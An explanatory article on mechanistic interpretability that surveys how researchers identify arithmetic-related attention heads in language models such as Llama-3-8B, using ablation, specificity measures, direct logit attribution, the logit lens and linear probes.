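# Telling arithmetic-specific attention heads from general-purpose representation heads in language models

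## Attention heads and how a language model adds two numbers

Attention heads are components that carry information from some positions in a text to others inside a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's large language models. Llama-3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2024, has 32 layers with 32 heads each, for a total of 1,024. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, want to know which of these heads matter for arithmetic.

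Llama-3-8B correctly completes the prompt "226 − 68 =" with 158. This prompt is the running example in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024). At the "=" sign, head 21 of layer 16 (L16H21, counting both from zero) attends to the first number, 226, as it does across the arithmetic prompts in the paper's dataset. *All for One* (Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues, 2025) found that the same head attends to the first number in sums of three numbers.

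L16H21 might be an arithmetic head, but a picture of its attention on arithmetic prompts isn't enough to show that. A head that fetches 226 for a subtraction might also fetch a year in a history essay or a price in an advertisement. It might also fetch something that no later part of the model uses. Nikankin and colleagues had more evidence than the picture, because they also altered heads and saw the answer change. To see why that step matters, we need to know what a head computes and what happens to its output.

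### Tokens, the residual stream and the parts of a layer

A language model splits its input into chunks called tokens. A token can be a word, a fragment of a word or, in Llama-3-8B, a whole number up to about a thousand. "226 − 68 =" is four tokens, usually preceded by a special marker for the start of the text. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through one layer after another.

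The vector at each position is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and the layers interact only through it. Each layer contains a set of attention heads and a feed-forward part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron). Both compute something from the stream and add the result back in:

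stream after the layer = stream before it + outputs of the heads + output of the MLP

Each component only adds to the stream, so information stays there unless a later component happens to add its negative. Once a head has added the value of 226 to the stream at the "=" sign, any later layer can use it, but none has to. A researcher may therefore be able to read a number out of the stream that the model never uses.

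The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to get a set of values called neurons, and multiplies those by a second matrix to produce its output. (Llama's version has an extra matrix that acts as a gate.) An MLP at the "=" sign has no access to the stream at "226" or "68". Only heads move information between positions, so if the subtraction is to happen at the end of the prompt, some heads must bring the operands there. Finding a head that attends to an operand is therefore not surprising, since the network's design makes it almost certain that a few exist.

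Models differ in how they connect attention heads and MLPs. In Llama, each MLP receives the residual stream after the heads in its layer have added to it. In GPT-J, an older open model with 6 billion parameters, the heads and MLP in each layer run in parallel on the same input, so only MLPs in later layers can use a head's output.

### What a head computes

Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the output of one head at position $i$ as

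$$\text{head}(i) = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\; x_j\, W_V\, W_O$$

Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j as it enters the layer, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are matrices learned in training. $W_V$ compresses $x_j$ into a shorter vector called the value, often 64 or 128 numbers long. The head sums the values from different positions, weighted by the attention weights $a_{ij}$. The output matrix $W_O$ expands this sum back to full width, and the head adds the result to the stream at position $i$. The sum stops at $i$ because a head has no access to later tokens.

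The weights come from a second pair of matrices:

$$a_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(x_i W_Q)\cdot(x_j W_K)}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

The vector $x_i W_Q$ is the query of the position that receives information, $x_j W_K$ is the key of the position that might supply it, and their dot product is a score for how well the two match. Dividing by the square root of the head's width $d_h$ keeps the scores in a workable range. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, even when no position has information relevant to the head. In that case, the weight very often goes to the first token of the prompt, which researchers call an attention sink.

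For example, suppose a head at the "=" sign gives a weight of 0.9 to "226" and 0.1 to the start marker. The head multiplies the stream at each of these two positions by $W_V W_O$, and its output is 0.9 times the first result plus 0.1 times the second. Words like "attend", "read" and "write" are shorthand for these multiplications.

The query-key part ($W_Q$ and $W_K$, often called the "QK circuit") determines which tokens the head attends to. The output-value part ($W_V$ and $W_O$, or "OV circuit") determines what information the head takes from those tokens and the form in which it writes that information. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two parts are separable, because once the weight on a source token is set, that token's effect on the output depends only on the token and the output-value matrices.

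L16H21's attention pattern reflects only its query-key part. It shows that the head reads from "226" but doesn't show what information the head copies, and by layer 16 that position holds many kinds of information. Nikankin and colleagues found neurons in the model's first MLP that respond to numbers above 100, others that respond to numbers near 170 or 17, and others that respond to numbers ending in 8. Each adds information about the number to the residual stream at the number's position. A head that attends to "226" could copy most of this information or only one narrow feature of it, so two heads with identical attention patterns can write entirely different things.

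The formula also makes it possible to study heads one at a time. The usual description of a transformer stacks the mixed values of all heads in a layer and multiplies the stack by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this equals running each head separately, with its own block of the matrix, and adding up the results. "The output of L16H21" is therefore a well-defined quantity, but the standard code uses the stacked version and doesn't compute it separately. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) explains that in GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the vector that comes out of the large matrix already mixes all the heads, so zeroing a head-sized slice of it removes part of every head's output without fully removing any one head. To isolate a head, the slice has to come from the stack before the multiplication.

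### Logits, and why the sums are so short

After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at the final position by the unembedding matrix $W_U$. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. To answer our example correctly, the model must give "158" the highest logit.

The final stream is a sum of everything that the components have added, so the logits split into a sum as well:

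$$\text{logits} = \sum_{\text{heads}} \text{head}\cdot W_U \;+\; \sum_{\text{MLPs}} \text{MLP}\cdot W_U \;+\; \text{embedding}\cdot W_U$$

(The formula leaves out a normalization step that rescales the whole stream, and researchers usually treat the scaling factor as a constant.) A head can thus raise the logit for "158" directly, through its own term in the sum, or indirectly, by supplying something that a later MLP needs. A head that only moves 226 to the end of the prompt may add almost nothing to the logit through its own term and still be necessary for the answer.

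This explanation covers the prediction of a single next token, which is why most studies of arithmetic choose sums where each operand and the answer are one token. A head can then read the number 226 from one position, and one set of logits covers the whole answer. If the model had to write 158 as 1, 5 and 8 in turn, researchers would have three predictions to explain, and some heads would process the digits already written.

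The range of numbers encoded as single tokens varies by model. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, report ranges of 0 to 999 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0 to 557 for Pythia-6.9B, and 0 to 361 for GPT-J when a space precedes the number. Nikankin and colleagues use a limit of 520 for both Pythia and GPT-J. Both studies use operands below these limits. Kantamneni and Tegmark add numbers from 0 to 99, while Nikankin and colleagues use operands up to 300 and exclude problems with negative results.

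Qwen and Gemma, two widely used families of open models, split numbers into single digits, so Mamidanna and colleagues exclude them. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that a model with single-digit tokens might lead to different conclusions, since the procedures people learn at school work digit by digit. They also search for the important components only on prompts that the model answers correctly, as do several of the other groups, so the results mostly describe how models get sums right.

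### The usual outline of a sum

Most of these studies find roughly the same process. Early layers encode each operand at its own position. In middle layers, a few heads copy the operands and the operator to the last position, where MLPs then produce the answer.

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, first outlined this process, mainly in GPT-J. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation*, found much the same process in two Llama-2 models, where fewer than 5% of the heads had a marked effect. The depth of the copying varies. Kantamneni and Tegmark place it mostly in layers 9 to 14 of GPT-J's 28, and Mamidanna and colleagues place it in layers 15 and 16 of Llama-3-8B. Researchers disagree about what the MLPs do with the operands. Nikankin and colleagues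 think they apply a large collection of rules of thumb, each shifting the answer slightly, while Kantamneni and Tegmark think the process is more like turning a dial.

The outline is not settled. It comes from a handful of models and very short prompts, and it leaves out heads that write the answer themselves, some of which Kantamneni and Tegmark report. It may also apply only to some kinds of addition prompt. Mamidanna and colleagues restricted Llama-3-8B so that the last position could take in information about the particular numbers elsewhere in the prompt only at layers 15 and 16. On bare additions, the restricted model still got about 85% of the answers that the full model gets right, but it got only 0.5% when the same additions were posed as a story about John's and Jane's cookies. The full model answers nearly all of those story problems, so it must use other routes for them.

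### Recording a run and disturbing it

Researchers can gather two kinds of evidence about a head. They can let the model run undisturbed and record a forward trace, which consists of attention patterns, head outputs, or those outputs multiplied by $W_U$. They can also intervene by changing an activation during the run and observing how the model's output changes.

The attention pattern of L16H21 belongs to the first kind. For the second kind, Nikankin and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B on a prompt such as "21 + 17 =" and stored the output of each component. They then ran "226 − 68 =", replaced one component's output with the stored one, and measured whether probability moved from 158 towards 38. Stolfo and colleagues had used the same procedure on whole layers. If the swap does not change the probabilities, the component made little difference on that prompt in that run, regardless of its attention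 pattern.

Researchers began to insist on this distinction in work outside arithmetic. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, trace the change to a series of papers from 2019. Jain and Wallace got identical predictions from a model using attention patterns very different from the ones it had learned. Michel and colleagues removed heads one at a time and found that the heads with the highest attention weights were often not the ones that mattered most. Attention patterns are still a good source of guesses, such as the guess about L16H21 based on the pattern at "226". Interventions can also mislead, because other heads may make up for the missing one, and a replaced activation may be unlike anything the model normally produces.

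### Which models the evidence comes from

Most of the models in these studies are small, with between 6 and 8 billion parameters, though Nikankin and colleagues also examined the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3. They are also old by the standards of the field. GPT-J dates from 2021, Pythia and Llama-2 from 2023, and Llama-3 and Llama-3.1 from 2024. Their accuracy at addition varies. On all 10,000 additions of two numbers below 100, Kantamneni and Tegmark measured an accuracy of 98.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, 80.5% for GPT-J and 77.2% for Pythia-6.9B. Mamidanna and colleagues, who used bare prompts and a slightly different range of numbers, measured only 56% for GPT-J and 58% for Pythia.

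Researchers have published very little about individual heads in far stronger models, and most of the newer work still uses small ones. *The Readout Shortcut* (2026) studies how models copy numbers from their own written working, and the heads involved are arranged differently in each of its three models. They cluster in layers 10 to 15 in a Llama model and are spread widely in a Qwen model, while in a Gemma model, removing a single head, L14H4, lowers performance by 19.4 percentage points. Results about one model's heads evidently need to be tested again before they are applied to another model. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) uses a larger model than most of this work, removing heads from Gemma 4 31B, a recent model about four times as large as Llama-3-8B. Removing head L27H28 did the most damage to both binary addition and plain copying.

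## What it means to call a head arithmetic-specific

The term "arithmetic head" has no standard definition, and people use it for at least five different claims. Two researchers could therefore agree that L27H28 in Gemma 4 31B matters for both addition and copying, but disagree about whether it is an arithmetic head.

### Five claims about one head

Take L16H21, the Llama-3-8B head that attends to 226 in "226 − 68 =". Calling it an arithmetic head could mean any of the following:

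- Its output contains numerical information, so that someone who had only the output could work out that the first number was 226.
- It affects arithmetic answers. Without it, the model gets more sums wrong or gives the right answers less probability.
- It affects arithmetic more than it affects other tasks.
- It performs a particular step, such as copying the first number to the "=" sign.
- The step it performs is itself arithmetic, such as subtracting or working out a carry.

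For L16H21, the evidence for copying is good, and the claim that it does arithmetic is almost certainly false. Llama passes information only forward through the text, so the residual stream at "226" can't depend on the 68 that comes later. Whatever the head copies from "226", it can't be the difference between the two numbers. (The 68 could in principle alter the head's attention weights, which depend on the stream at "=", but on average the head attends to the first number whatever the second one is.)

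This argument doesn't work for L15H13, which attends to the second number, because that position comes after 226 and could hold a partial result. Nikankin and colleagues tested this by blocking the attention that brings information from earlier tokens into the positions these heads read. The circuit performed as well as before, which suggests that each head copies information about a single token.

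For experiments, the most useful definition of an arithmetic-specific head is a head whose removal harms arithmetic clearly more than it harms suitable control tasks without arithmetic. A representation head is one whose output carries features that a researcher can decode, such as the value of a number. One head can easily be both. For example, a head that moves operands has to carry their values to the MLPs at the "=" sign, which use them to compute the answer. A researcher can therefore decode an operand such as 226 from the head's output, and removing the head breaks the calculation. Calling a head a representation head also doesn't specify whether the model uses the information for arithmetic only, for many tasks or for nothing at all.

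### What moves a claim up the ladder

In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Juli Huang ranks five kinds of claims about a head from weakest to strongest: correlation, decodability, intervention effect, specific causal contribution and mechanistic role. Each claim after the first requires evidence beyond what the previous one requires.

Correlation means only that something about the head varies with the task or the input. For example, L16H21 attends to the first number on arithmetic prompts.

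To show that a number is decodable from a head's output, a researcher trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the number from that output and checks that it succeeds on new prompts. This evidence still comes from running the model without intervening on it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) places probing at the level of association in Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy, which separates association, intervention and counterfactuals. In the paper's example of a model that refuses harmful requests, refusal is decodable at a layer if the activations there predict it. But the layer doesn't necessarily compute refusal, because something earlier in the model could cause both the activations and the refusal. Likewise, 226 can be decodable from a head's output even if the model gets the value it uses in another way.

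A head has an intervention effect if changing its output makes the correct answer less likely. Huang also requires the effect to appear on prompts that weren't used to choose the head, and to exceed the effect of removing randomly chosen heads, including heads from the same layers. Without these conditions, a researcher who ranks 1,024 heads will always find a top five to report, partly by luck.

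Showing that a head makes a causal contribution specific to arithmetic requires a control task. Removing the head must harm arithmetic more than the control task, by a wider margin than chance would explain.

To show that a head has a mechanistic role, a researcher has to show what it contributes. Suppose we take L16H21's output on "300 − 17 =" and insert it into a run on "226 − 68 =". If the head carries the first number, the answer should move from 158 towards 232, which is 300 − 68. If it carries a finished result, the answer should move towards 283, which is 300 − 17. An ablation can't distinguish these cases, because removing the head would lower the probability of 158 in both.

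Even a successful swap depends on assumptions. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) lists three for activation patching: the chosen components account for all the causal routes, the patch doesn't activate a normally dormant route, and the metric reflects the property of interest. Lin and Liu examined ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section stating its assumptions, though six discussed some of them. A second audit, of 30 papers, also found no such section, but its coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, so it is weak evidence about the full texts.

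Lin and Liu complain that researchers often treat a good score as if it settled what a component does. One such score is faithfulness, which Nikankin and colleagues measured in Llama-3-8B by keeping all the MLPs and only six attention heads, and replacing the other heads with their average outputs. The model retained about 97% of its performance on addition, subtraction and division. For multiplication, they had to keep 20 heads to reach 90%. These figures are good evidence that the selected heads are nearly enough for such prompts, but they don't show what any one head does or whether the model also needs it for other tasks.

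Huang's ladder places mechanistic role above specific contribution, but a head can have a well-understood role without being specific to anything. If L16H21 turned out to copy numbers in every kind of text, we would know what it does, but it would still fail the specificity test. It is safer to treat what a head does and how specific it is as separate questions.

### Measuring specificity

Huang measures damage by the log-probability of the correct answer, using natural logarithms, so the unit is the nat. Losing one nat divides the probability by about 2.72. Losing 0.60 nats leaves 55% of the original probability, and losing 0.02 leaves 98%. The cost of removing head $h$ on a task $T$, averaged over prompts, is

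$$\text{cost}_T(h) = \overline{\log p(\text{correct})}_{\text{intact}} - \overline{\log p(\text{correct})}_{\text{without } h}$$

and the head's specificity is the difference between two such costs:

$$\text{specificity}(h) = \text{cost}_{\text{arithmetic}}(h) - \text{cost}_{\text{control}}(h)$$

Here are two invented heads, with costs in nats:

| Invented head | Cost on sums | Cost on copying | Specificity |
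|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.28 |

Suppose the intact model gives the right answer a probability of 0.90 on both sums and copying. Without head A, that probability falls to 0.49 on sums and 0.52 on copying. Without head B, it falls to 0.67 on sums but only to 0.88 on copying. Head A matters more to arithmetic, but head B is more specific to it because removing head B barely affects copying. A researcher who tests only sums will therefore mistake head A for the more arithmetic-specific head.

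Head B's specificity of 0.28 needs to be compared with that of random heads, because removing almost any head hurts some tasks more than others. If 90% of random heads had a specificity between −0.12 and 0.12 (also invented), head A would be unremarkable and head B would stand out. Huang draws 1,000 random groups of heads, each the same size as the group under test, and counts the number $k$ whose specificity is at least as high as the tested group's. The p-value is $(k+1)/1001$. Huang's test reversed the roles used here, with copying as the target and arithmetic as the control, and found no robust specificity in GPT-2.

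Subtracting one loss increase from the other also has a weakness. Suppose removing a head C raises the loss by 1.20 nats on sums and 0.90 on copying. Its specificity is 0.30, slightly above head B's, although removing it greatly worsens performance on both tasks. Researchers should therefore report both increases along with the difference. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, avoid this problem by defining a task-specific head as one whose removal substantially lowers performance on one task and has minimal effect on unrelated ones.

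They also found heads similar to head C, which they call universal heads. When they zeroed L1H29 in Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy fell by 81 percentage points on maths, 63 on code and 38 on general benchmarks. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the model often kept repeating one sentence. On one set of coding problems, it answered every question with a function that tests for prime numbers. Performance on their language tasks, rhyming and swearing, didn't fall at all, so L1H29 would have looked highly specific to arithmetic if those had been the only controls.

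### When the baselines differ

Raw differences can also mislead when the model is much better at one task than the other. Suppose that on both tasks, removing a head lowers the correct answer's logit by 1 relative to every other token, so the damage inside the model is the same by that measure. If the correct answer's probability started at 0.95 on copying, it falls to 0.87, and the loss rises by 0.08 nats. If it started at 0.30 on sums, it falls to 0.14, and the loss rises by 0.79 nats. The head gets a specificity of 0.71, all of which comes from the difference in baselines.

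The gap can be very large. In Huang's experiment, GPT-2's log-probability averaged −0.83 nats on copying and −7.44 on arithmetic, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 44% and 0.06%. A loss of 0.3 nats lowers the first to 32% and the second to 0.04%, so the model is wrong on arithmetic both before and after the loss.

Psychologists have worried about this problem for decades. *To transform or not to transform*, a paper on reaction times, describes younger adults who take 600 milliseconds to respond to a word after a related one and 700 after an unrelated one, while older adults take 780 and 910. The related word seems to help the older group more (130 milliseconds against 100), but on a logarithmic scale the two benefits are identical. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) builds on Geoff Loftus's 1978 argument that a change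 of scale can remove any interaction like this one, where one effect is larger than another but the order of the conditions never reverses.

Ablating head A hurts performance more than ablating head B on both tasks, so both ablations might do the same general damage in different amounts. Copying performance might hold steady under slight damage and then drop sharply, in which case head B would look arithmetic-specific only because ablating it does less damage.

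Suppose ablating a hypothetical head D raised the loss by 0.05 nats on sums and 0.70 on copying. This would count against the explanation, because head B does more harm than head D on sums but less on copying. Stretching or squeezing the scale for either task can't change the order of the heads within that task, so no single amount of general damage per head fits both results. Neuroscientists call such a reversal a double dissociation and have long used it to locate mental functions in the brain. Pedersen, Kellen and colleagues (2025), in *Discourse on measurement*, caution that some conclusions from dissociations hold only if researchers represent the measured quantity in a particular way. A reversal also doesn't reveal which difference between the tasks is responsible. If the sums consist of digits and the copying task of words, heads B and D may differ in how they handle digits and have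 nothing to do with addition.

### Hard cases

A head that retrieves numbers for any purpose will look arithmetic-specific if the control task is rhyming or general knowledge, but not if it is number copying. The result from number copying is the one to trust, because that control keeps the numbers and removes only the calculation. A good copying task would use the same two numbers in a similar format and ask the model to repeat the first.

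Bair and colleagues did not include such a control. Removing L16H21 and L15H13 from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its GSM8K score by 35 percentage points, while removing the five most important maths heads lowered scores on general benchmarks by only about one point. The five heads are therefore not essential to everything the model does, but they could still fetch numbers for tasks other than arithmetic. *Information Flow Routes* (2024) has a similar gap. It reports that the most important heads for addition are among the least important on C4, a large collection of web text. Most web text requires little number fetching, so a head that fetches numbers for any task could also have low average importance there.

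A head that serves all four operators but nothing outside arithmetic is arithmetic-specific. The word "general" can be confusing here because Nikankin and colleagues call L16H21, L15H13 and L2H2 (which attends to the operator) "general arithmetic heads". They mean that the three heads matter for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and they did not test them on other tasks. A researcher looking for subtraction heads would use addition as the control and so count these three as general. L13H21 would be a better candidate, since it belongs to the circuits for subtraction and multiplication but not to those for addition and division. *Information Flow Routes* likewise reports that the important heads for addition and subtraction largely overlap, with several active for only one of the two.

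A third head might operate only in sums and do nothing there except copy. By the definition above it is arithmetic-specific, even though it does no arithmetic, because the label describes when the model relies on the head rather than what the head does. L16H21 would be such a head if the model could still copy numbers without it.

The definition does not work for a transformer that can only do arithmetic. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained small models to add numbers digit by digit. Their basic model has two layers with three heads each, handles five-digit numbers and makes at most about one mistake per million sums. Every head it uses is trivially an arithmetic head, and without a control task there is no control result to subtract in the specificity formula.

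Quirke and colleagues instead compared different parts of addition. Sums like 44444 + 55556 = 100000 are the hardest for the model because it writes the answer from left to right, and the first digit depends on a carry that runs through every column. The researchers sorted sums by how far the carry runs, replaced the output of each head or MLP at each token position with its average, and recorded which answer digits and which kinds of sum went wrong. A component that matters only when a carry runs through several columns is usefully specific to those sums, relative to easier ones.

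Some of these heads also seem to do more than copy. For each pair of digits, the model must work out whether they produce a carry (a total of 10 or more), produce one only if another carry arrives (exactly 9), or can't produce one (8 or less). Quirke and colleagues assign this step to heads in the first layer. A head that attends to both digits adds their value vectors together, so its output can depend on the pair. They analysed outputs at several points in the model, and many fell into three clusters that matched the three cases.

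To compare addition with a second task, they then copied a trained addition model into a larger untrained one and trained that model on a mix of 80% subtraction and 20% addition. One of these mixed models used 48 of the inserted components, of which 42 helped with addition, 40 with subtractions that have a positive answer and 29 with those that have a negative answer. Most components that had previously done only addition now did both. The model learned to subtract with addition components already in place, which probably explains much of this sharing, so the result is weak evidence about how much a large language model shares between the two operations.

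## What a forward pass shows about a head

A forward pass of Llama-3-8B on "226 − 68 =" gives an attention pattern and an output vector for each of the model's 1,024 heads. Researchers can look at where a head attends, project its output onto the vocabulary, train a probe on it, or compare it with the head's outputs on other prompts. Some instead examine the head's weights without running the model. These methods change nothing inside the model, so they don't show whether the answer would be different without the head.

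### Where a head attends

An attention pattern takes no extra calculation, because the model already computes the weights $a_{ij}$. The pattern shows which positions could have contributed to the head's output, since a token with a weight of zero adds nothing. Early studies of transformers found heads with grammatical patterns, such as one linking "baked" to "cake", and researchers began to read much more into such patterns, commonly presenting them as explanations of a model's output.

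The objections began in 2019, when Jain and Wallace showed that a model could reach the same prediction with altered attention weights. The same year, Serrano and Smith found that deleting heavily attended tokens often changed little, while deleting lightly attended ones sometimes ruined the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that the critics and defenders wanted different things from an explanation. According to Kadem and Zheng, Wiegreffe and Pinter separated plausibility, which is whether an explanation makes sense to a person, from faithfulness, which is whether it reflects what the model actually uses. An attention pattern can have either property without the other. Jain and Wallace's result therefore doesn't settle whether the model relied on its original weights.

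In 2020, Jacovi and Goldberg made faithfulness testable. If an explanation is faithful, removing the parts it identifies as important should hurt performance, and removing the other parts should not. An attention pattern can supply the prediction for such a test, but running the test requires removing the head.

A head's attention pattern can wrongly suggest that the head is important for a task. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, gave 17 models sequences of seven words in a pattern such as AAABAAA and asked for the eighth, which here is B. Many heads, called "novelty heads", attended mostly to the word that appeared only once, which is also the answer in five of the eight patterns. Zeroing the 800 most novelty-like heads in Llama-3.1-70B, nearly 16% of the total, lowered accuracy only from 71.5% to 63.5%, while removing 800 random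 heads typically took it below 50%. The heads that mattered most for the task attended to the same word on the same five patterns, so the two groups couldn't be distinguished by where they attended.

### What a head adds to the answer's logit

Direct logit attribution measures a head's own term in the sum that produces the logits. A researcher picks the correct answer and a rival, say 158 and 294 (the result of adding 68 instead of subtracting it), and takes the difference between their columns in the unembedding matrix. The attribution is the dot product of the head's output with that difference:

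$$\text{DLA}(h) = \text{head}_h \cdot (u_{158} - u_{294})$$

A positive value means that the head directly pushes the output towards 158 over 294. If we treat the final normalization as a constant, the value is exactly what the head contributed directly in that run. It can't distinguish an essential operand-moving head from one that does nothing, since both can score near zero.

The same calculation also shows why attention weights can mislead. A head's output is a weighted sum over source tokens, so its attribution splits in the same way:

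$$\text{DLA}(h) = \sum_j a_{ij}\,\big(x_j W_V W_O\big)\cdot(u_{158} - u_{294})$$

As an invented example, suppose a head gives a comma an attention weight of 0.60 and a label a weight of 0.10. If the comma's transformed vector has a dot product of −0.02 with the answer direction and the label's has −1.50, the comma contributes −0.012 and the label −0.150. The comma has less than a tenth of the label's effect even though it gets six times as much attention.

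In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) found a milder version of this in three small Pythia models. Function-vector heads carry information about which task the examples in a prompt demonstrate. Wang's prompts gave four labelled pairs of digits, then a fifth pair for the model to label. The prompts didn't state the rule, which might be, for example, that a pair gets the label A if its digits add up to more than 7. Some heads, which Wang calls writers, pushed towards the correct label, while others, which Wang calls cancellers, pushed against it.

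Cancellers gave 15 to 29% of their attention to the comma and space that separate items, compared with 4 to 17% for writers, and they gave less attention than writers to the example labels. But in 20 of the 27 cases where a head counted as a canceller, most of its attribution came from the digits and labels rather than the formatting. For L11H4 in Pythia-410M, the strongest canceller in that model, almost all of the negative attribution came from the example labels. When Wang shuffled this head's value vectors but kept its attention weights fixed, the negative attribution fell by 82% on one family of rules and 52% on another.

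Attribution also shows the direction of a head's contribution, which attention can't. Wang used it to select 20 to 30 candidate heads for each combination of model and rule family, then tested each head's direct effect by intervention. Only 11 to 15 per combination passed. Removing the cancellers, the heads that work against the correct label, raised accuracy in all six combinations, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. In Pythia-410M on one rule family, removing the writers, which favor the correct label, lowered its log-probability advantage by 0.25 nats, and removing the cancellers raised it by 0.29. Removing both groups changed almost nothing, so a test of the combined group alone would have made these heads look unimportant.

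The models were only 55 to 61% accurate at choosing between two labels, so the heads were supporting or opposing a weak skill. The heads' roles also depended on the task. When Wang switched to antonym prompts, removing one group of cancellers lowered the correct answer's logit by 1.56, so those heads had been helping. A head could likewise have a negative attribution on subtraction and a positive one on addition, so researchers need to measure both.

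### The logit lens and reading a head from its weights

Direct logit attribution requires choosing answers in advance. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, instead ranks the whole vocabulary by multiplying an intermediate vector by the unembedding matrix. Researchers usually apply it to the residual stream. If "158" ranks first at the "=" sign after some middle layer, the answer is already present there in a form that the output stage could read, but the ranking doesn't identify which head or MLP put it there.

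Researchers can also apply the logit lens to a single head's output. If the top token for L16H21's output were "226", that would be decent evidence that the head carries the first number. If the top tokens were nonsense, we'd learn very little, because only the final residual stream has to be in a form the unembedding matrix can decode. A head in layer 16 could write 226 in a form that later MLPs can use but the lens can't show.

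Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, extend this idea so that it needs no prompts. Their method, MAPS, multiplies four matrices from the trained model:

$$M = E\,W_V W_O\,W_U$$

$E$ is the embedding matrix, which holds the starting vector for every token. The row of $M$ for "France" scores each token in the vocabulary by how strongly the head would promote it after attending to the bare embedding of "France". To test for a relation such as country to capital, Elhelo and Geva take a list of pairs like France and Paris and count how often the second word is among the top 10 scores in the first word's row (the top 25 for Llama-3.1, which has a larger vocabulary). If this happens for at least 15% of the pairs, they say the head implements the relation.

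They compared these scores with the heads' behavior in real runs. In Llama-3.1-8B, they used prompts such as "This is a document about England", applied the lens to each head's output, and checked how often the head promoted the expected word. The correlation between the two scores was 0.85 for mapping a country to its capital. For mapping a word to its last letter, it was 0.67 when the head could attend only to the word itself and 0.36 when it could also attend to the rest of the prompt, so the context changed what some heads did.

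Elhelo and Geva also checked the labels causally. They zeroed the heads with the highest scores for a relation and compared the damage with that from removing random heads, and with the damage on control tasks that don't need the relation. These are some of the results for one model, as the share of correct answers:

| Relation | Intact | Without its heads | Without random heads | Controls, intact | Controls, without its heads |
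|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year to following year | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Country to capital | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Copying | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Word to first letter | 0.91 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Adjective to comparative | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.63 |

The top row is the closest to arithmetic. Removing those heads destroyed the ability to give the next year and barely affected the controls. The comparative heads look much less specific, since removing them lowered the controls by 29 points. The experiments removed up to 150 heads at once, or 250 in the largest model, so they support a claim about the group but not about any particular head.

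MAPS is limited for sums because each row of $M$ starts from one token. The matrix can describe adding one to a year, but not subtracting 68 from 226, which depends on two tokens. It also leaves out the query and key matrices, so it doesn't show when the head attends to a number. An operand-moving head would appear in $M$ as a head that copies numbers, provided that it writes them in a form resembling the output vocabulary, but the matrix wouldn't show whether it copies them only in sums.

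### What a probe can decode

Probes avoid the problem of format, because a researcher trains the decoder instead of borrowing the model's own output matrix. If the probe is a linear formula that predicts the first operand $y$ from a head's output, its score on new sums is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y - \hat{y})^2}{\sum (y - \bar{y})^2}$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the prediction and $\bar{y}$ the average operand. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than guessing the average every time. A high score establishes that the number is in the output and that a simple calculation can extract it. Fitting circles or a helix to head outputs, as Kantamneni and Tegmark do, is a more structured measurement of the same kind.

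Probe scores may not single out any head. Shkolnikov (2026) trained a separate probe on each of the 16 heads in layer 20 of DINOv2-L, a vision model, to predict how far the fingers were bent in photographs of hands. Each probe was trained on 6,400 images and tested on 1,600 new ones. The ten best heads had $R^2$ values from 0.459 to 0.479, and all 16 were between 0.40 and 0.48. A probe on the whole layer's features reached 0.523, so nearly any single head held most of the information that the probe could extract from the layer. A ranking would put head 6 (0.479) above head 14 (0.478), but that difference is too small to matter. Shkolnikov didn't ablate any heads, so we don't know whether the model relies on one of them, all of them or none.

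Another result from Shkolnikov shows that a model can hold information but make poor use of it in its answers. In the untuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which takes both images and text, a linear probe on an inner layer estimated the finger angles with an average error of 7.3 degrees. When the model stated the angles in words, its best average error was 20.0 degrees, even with three worked examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning on 2,000 images reduced the error in its written answers to 7.5 degrees.

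### Heads named for mathematics

Some studies name a head's function directly from probe accuracy. In *Investigating the Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) broke questions about images into 5,744 short subquestions and labelled each with one of eight functions, including "math reasoning", which covers counting, arithmetic, comparison and logic. They trained a probe on each head's outputs to distinguish math subquestions from the rest. For about 2% of heads in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the probe was more than 90% accurate.

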